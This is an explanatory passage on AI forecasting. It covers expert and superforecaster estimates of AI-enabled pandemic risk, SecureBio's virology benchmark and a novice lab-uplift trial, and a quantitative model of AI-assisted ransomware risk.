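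Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the changes but thinks some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Forecasters had some reason to wait for METR, since the companies benefit from appearing to move fast and METR does not. But if forecasters had discounted the companies' statements too heavily, part of November's revision corrects an old mistake rather than reflecting new information.

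Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, which the company can meet by observing such progress or by expecting it. Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed when METR's report came out. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement was therefore a forecast, and it adds less evidence than it may seem to.

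Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject urgent. They warned of possible errors in the modelling but considered it very unlikely that these would undermine the main conclusions. They also forecast a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If it does, the most confident of them will have a Brier score of 0.12 on that question and the least confident 0.42. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed. Forecasts of the Superhuman AI Researcher will be harder to score because its definition depends on which researchers a company would choose to keep, which the company may not tell outsiders. The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if companies or governments slow AI development in 2027, nobody will be able to say for certain whether the forecasts were right.

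## Expert estimates of when AI would match virologists

Estimates of the harm AI may do can also depend on forecasts of its abilities. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would match expert virologists on a difficult test, and how much likelier a human-caused epidemic would be if it did. AI reached that level within months, but its effect on the risk of an epidemic may never be known.

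### What the panel forecast

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts had doctorates and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory research. The institute invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Only about 3% took part, and they may have been more worried about the subject than those who didn't.

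Panellists estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again on various assumptions, including 13 about what tests of AI would show in early 2026. These are some of the experts' medians:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
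| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on sales of synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. The 0.4% figure is the estimated risk with safeguards in the influenza scenario, where the risk without them was 1.25%. TIME mistakenly presented it as the level to which safeguards could reduce the 1.5% risk.

The median respondent expected AI to match the top team after 2030. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already matched it, so the forecast was at least five years too late.

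### The test and the human comparison

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, built and ran the test. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions about practical laboratory problems. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

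To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from their own specialties. The virologists averaged 22.1%. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and it beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared them on the same questions. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) evaluated 27 models and also found that o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions. Because it used SecureBio's questions, this result supports SecureBio's scoring but is not a separate test of the models' virology ability.

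The human score was low even though virologists wrote the questions. SecureBio explains that each official answer is one a few experts agreed on, and a single expert often fails to identify it. A language model has learned from the writings of the whole field and is surprisingly good at identifying these agreed answers.

The panel's question was about when AI would match the best of five teams, whose members could pool what they knew. That is a higher standard than matching the average virologist. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how groups of experts do on the test. The forecasting institute and SecureBio then found that o3 matched the top group, which shows that the forecast date was wrong. TIME relied on the comparison with individual virologists, which would not have been enough to show this.

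The panellists' error was partly excusable because, according to TIME, they did not know SecureBio was testing AI for this ability. They had to guess how good AI already was as well as how fast it would improve. The first model to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had come out in February 2024, ten months before the survey began, so much of their error may have been in judging what AI could already do. The AI Digest's respondents, who forecast benchmark scores well for 2025, knew the starting scores.

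Matching virologists was one of 13 capabilities that the experts forecast. The institute thought AI had probably reached one other by mid-2025. Most experts had expected AI to reach the capabilities between 2030 and 2040, so by 2025 it was possible to show that their forecasts were too late, but not that they were too early.

### A high score and real laboratory work

SecureBio does not present the test as a measure of danger. The test covers standard methods that researchers use daily, and SecureBio left out material it judged too hazardous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer's account of its own model, describes the test as measuring "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", which would also require someone to carry out the advice.

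Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models, without their usual safety filters. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

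That result is less conclusive than it looks, because only nine people in the trial finished. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the success rate. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Yet they became less convinced during the trial that AI was helping them, while the internet-only group became more convinced that it would have helped.

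Novices did much better on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI could bring people with limited training to expert level or beyond. The two results are compatible if the remaining obstacle is manual skill, or knowing what to do when an experiment doesn't look as described in the instructions. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, so it is poor evidence about what current AI would add.

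### Whether the wrong date discredits the risk estimate

The forecast of 1.5% can't be scored in any useful way. AI has met the condition, and 2028 will come, but the most likely outcome on either figure is that no such epidemic happens. A year without one has a probability of 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%, and 99.7% if it is 0.3%. To make the evidence favour the lower figure by ten to one would take n years, where

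(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ = 10,

which gives n ≈ 190. An epidemic would be stronger evidence for the higher figure, though people would still have to establish its cause, and a single case could be bad luck.

Experts who were wrong about when AI would match virologists may still deserve trust on the risk, because the two questions call for different knowledge. An engineer who can't predict earthquakes may know very well which buildings would fall in one. Similarly, a biosecurity expert can misjudge how fast AI improves and still understand what stops most people from causing an epidemic.

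A counterargument is that the risk estimate also depends on what kind of AI the panellists imagined. A panellist who thought AI would not match the top team until the 2030s may have pictured an AI much more capable than o3 when asked to imagine this happening by early 2026. Her 1.5% risk estimate would then apply to that imagined system. If the test was easier for AI than she expected, passing it is also weaker evidence of danger than she assumed.

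This objection seems right, so nobody should apply the 1.5% estimate to o3 without asking the panel again, though the estimate is still worth considering. TIME did apply it to current AI without a new survey, in the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The institute told TIME that it planned to re-survey the same experts, which would show whether they changed their minds as much as they had said they would.

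The median expert gave a higher risk if AI did well on a test (1.5%) than if AI actually enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus (1.25%), even though the second condition sounds much more dangerous. The difference is small and so was the panel, but this suggests that the estimates are too rough to rank the scenarios.

A later survey gives further reason for doubt. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial:

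| Share completing the core tasks | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Here the forecasters expected too much of AI. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the result, although there were only 17 of them. This weakens the claim that subject experts can be trusted on the practical side even when they misjudge AI. The error in the forecast date also doesn't show in which direction, if any, the risk estimates were wrong, because people can underestimate AI's test scores and still overestimate how much those scores matter in a laboratory.

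The 77 forecasters' median estimate of the risk for 2028 was 0.3%, although AI had by then passed the test that was expected to raise it to 1.5%. Their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which would normally make the estimate higher. This does not prove that the first panel would have kept its estimate at 0.3%, because the second panel had different members, some of whom may not have known about the test result or may have been counting on safeguards. After learning how the trial had gone, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

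Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. The median estimate slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, whereas in the earlier study a high test score alone had multiplied the risk by five. Direct evidence that AI helps novices in a laboratory should count for more than a test score, so at least one of these estimates is probably far from correct. This inconsistency is a better reason to be wary of the 1.5% estimate than the forecasters' error about the date. In the institute's earlier tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to people's estimates of long-run risk.

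The people who supply the evidence also overlap. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, whose team tested the AI models, co-wrote the 2025 forecasting study. Luca Righetti co-wrote both that study and the report on the laboratory trial. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a separate paper, thanks Donoughe, three of the trial's authors and the forecasting institute. Any agreement among these works is therefore not fully independent.

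### How the date affects total risk

Suppose that the yearly risk is b before AI has the ability and c afterwards. Over ten years, if AI gets the ability after k years, the expected number of epidemics is

k × b + (10 − k) × c.

Placing the ability d years too late therefore makes the total too low by d × (c − b). Take the ten years from 2026 to 2035 and let b be 0.3%:

| Yearly risk once AI has the ability | Ability from 2031 | Ability from 2026 | Effect of the five-year error |
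|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.090 | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| 0.6% | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.015 |
| 0.3% | 0.030 | 0.030 | none |

In the first row, the five-year error in the date leaves out 0.06 expected epidemics, or 6,000 expected deaths if each epidemic kills 100,000 people. In the last row, the date makes no difference. With the date known, changing the later risk, which nobody can score, from 1.5% to 0.6% lowers the total by 0.09 expected epidemics. That is more than the effect of the date error.

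The example is simplified. It uses 0.3% as the risk if AI lacks the ability, but the panel's baseline already included some chance that AI would have it by 2028. It also leaves out safeguards, which could lower c as AI improves.

### A risk model that preserves disagreement

A later model of cyberattacks breaks the step from test score to harm into smaller judgments. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the non-profit SaferAI, calculate expected yearly damage as

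attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues built nine such models and asked a panel of human experts to estimate the inputs to one of them, on ransomware attacks against small businesses. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached agreed to take part. The experts estimated the value each input would have if AI could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters and answered again. With ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, a full set was 50 estimates per person in each round, though the researchers skipped inputs that already had a high chance of success.

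The experts did not have to agree, and the calculation preserves their disagreement. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that person's answers, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes nothing, and another thinks it will quadruple both the number of attackers and the damage from each success. Averaging each input first would multiply the total damage by 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, which neither expert believes. Drawing from one expert at a time gives multipliers near 1 in half the runs and near 16 in the other half, with a mean of 8.5.

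A mean calculated this way is sensitive to extreme views. If eight of nine experts thought AI would double the damage and the ninth thought it would multiply it by 100, the mean would be almost 13. Something similar seems to have happened in the ransomware model, where the mean lay above the middle half of the results. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

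For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and one human specialist reviewed the results. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The five simulated experts also disagreed less than the real ones, as expected, since all five were the same AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that benchmarks comparing human and AI forecasters have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

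Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. But their method avoids the virology panel's error, because the experts never had to say when AI would reach a given score. They assumed that the best AI at the time could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. By the end of 2025 the best score was 82%, and a user of the model can enter the new level without asking the experts again. The link between the score and the damage is still a judgment, as it was in the virology study. But ransomware attacks are common, so researchers can check at least some of the estimates, such as the number of attacks and the losses from each, against what happens over the next few years.
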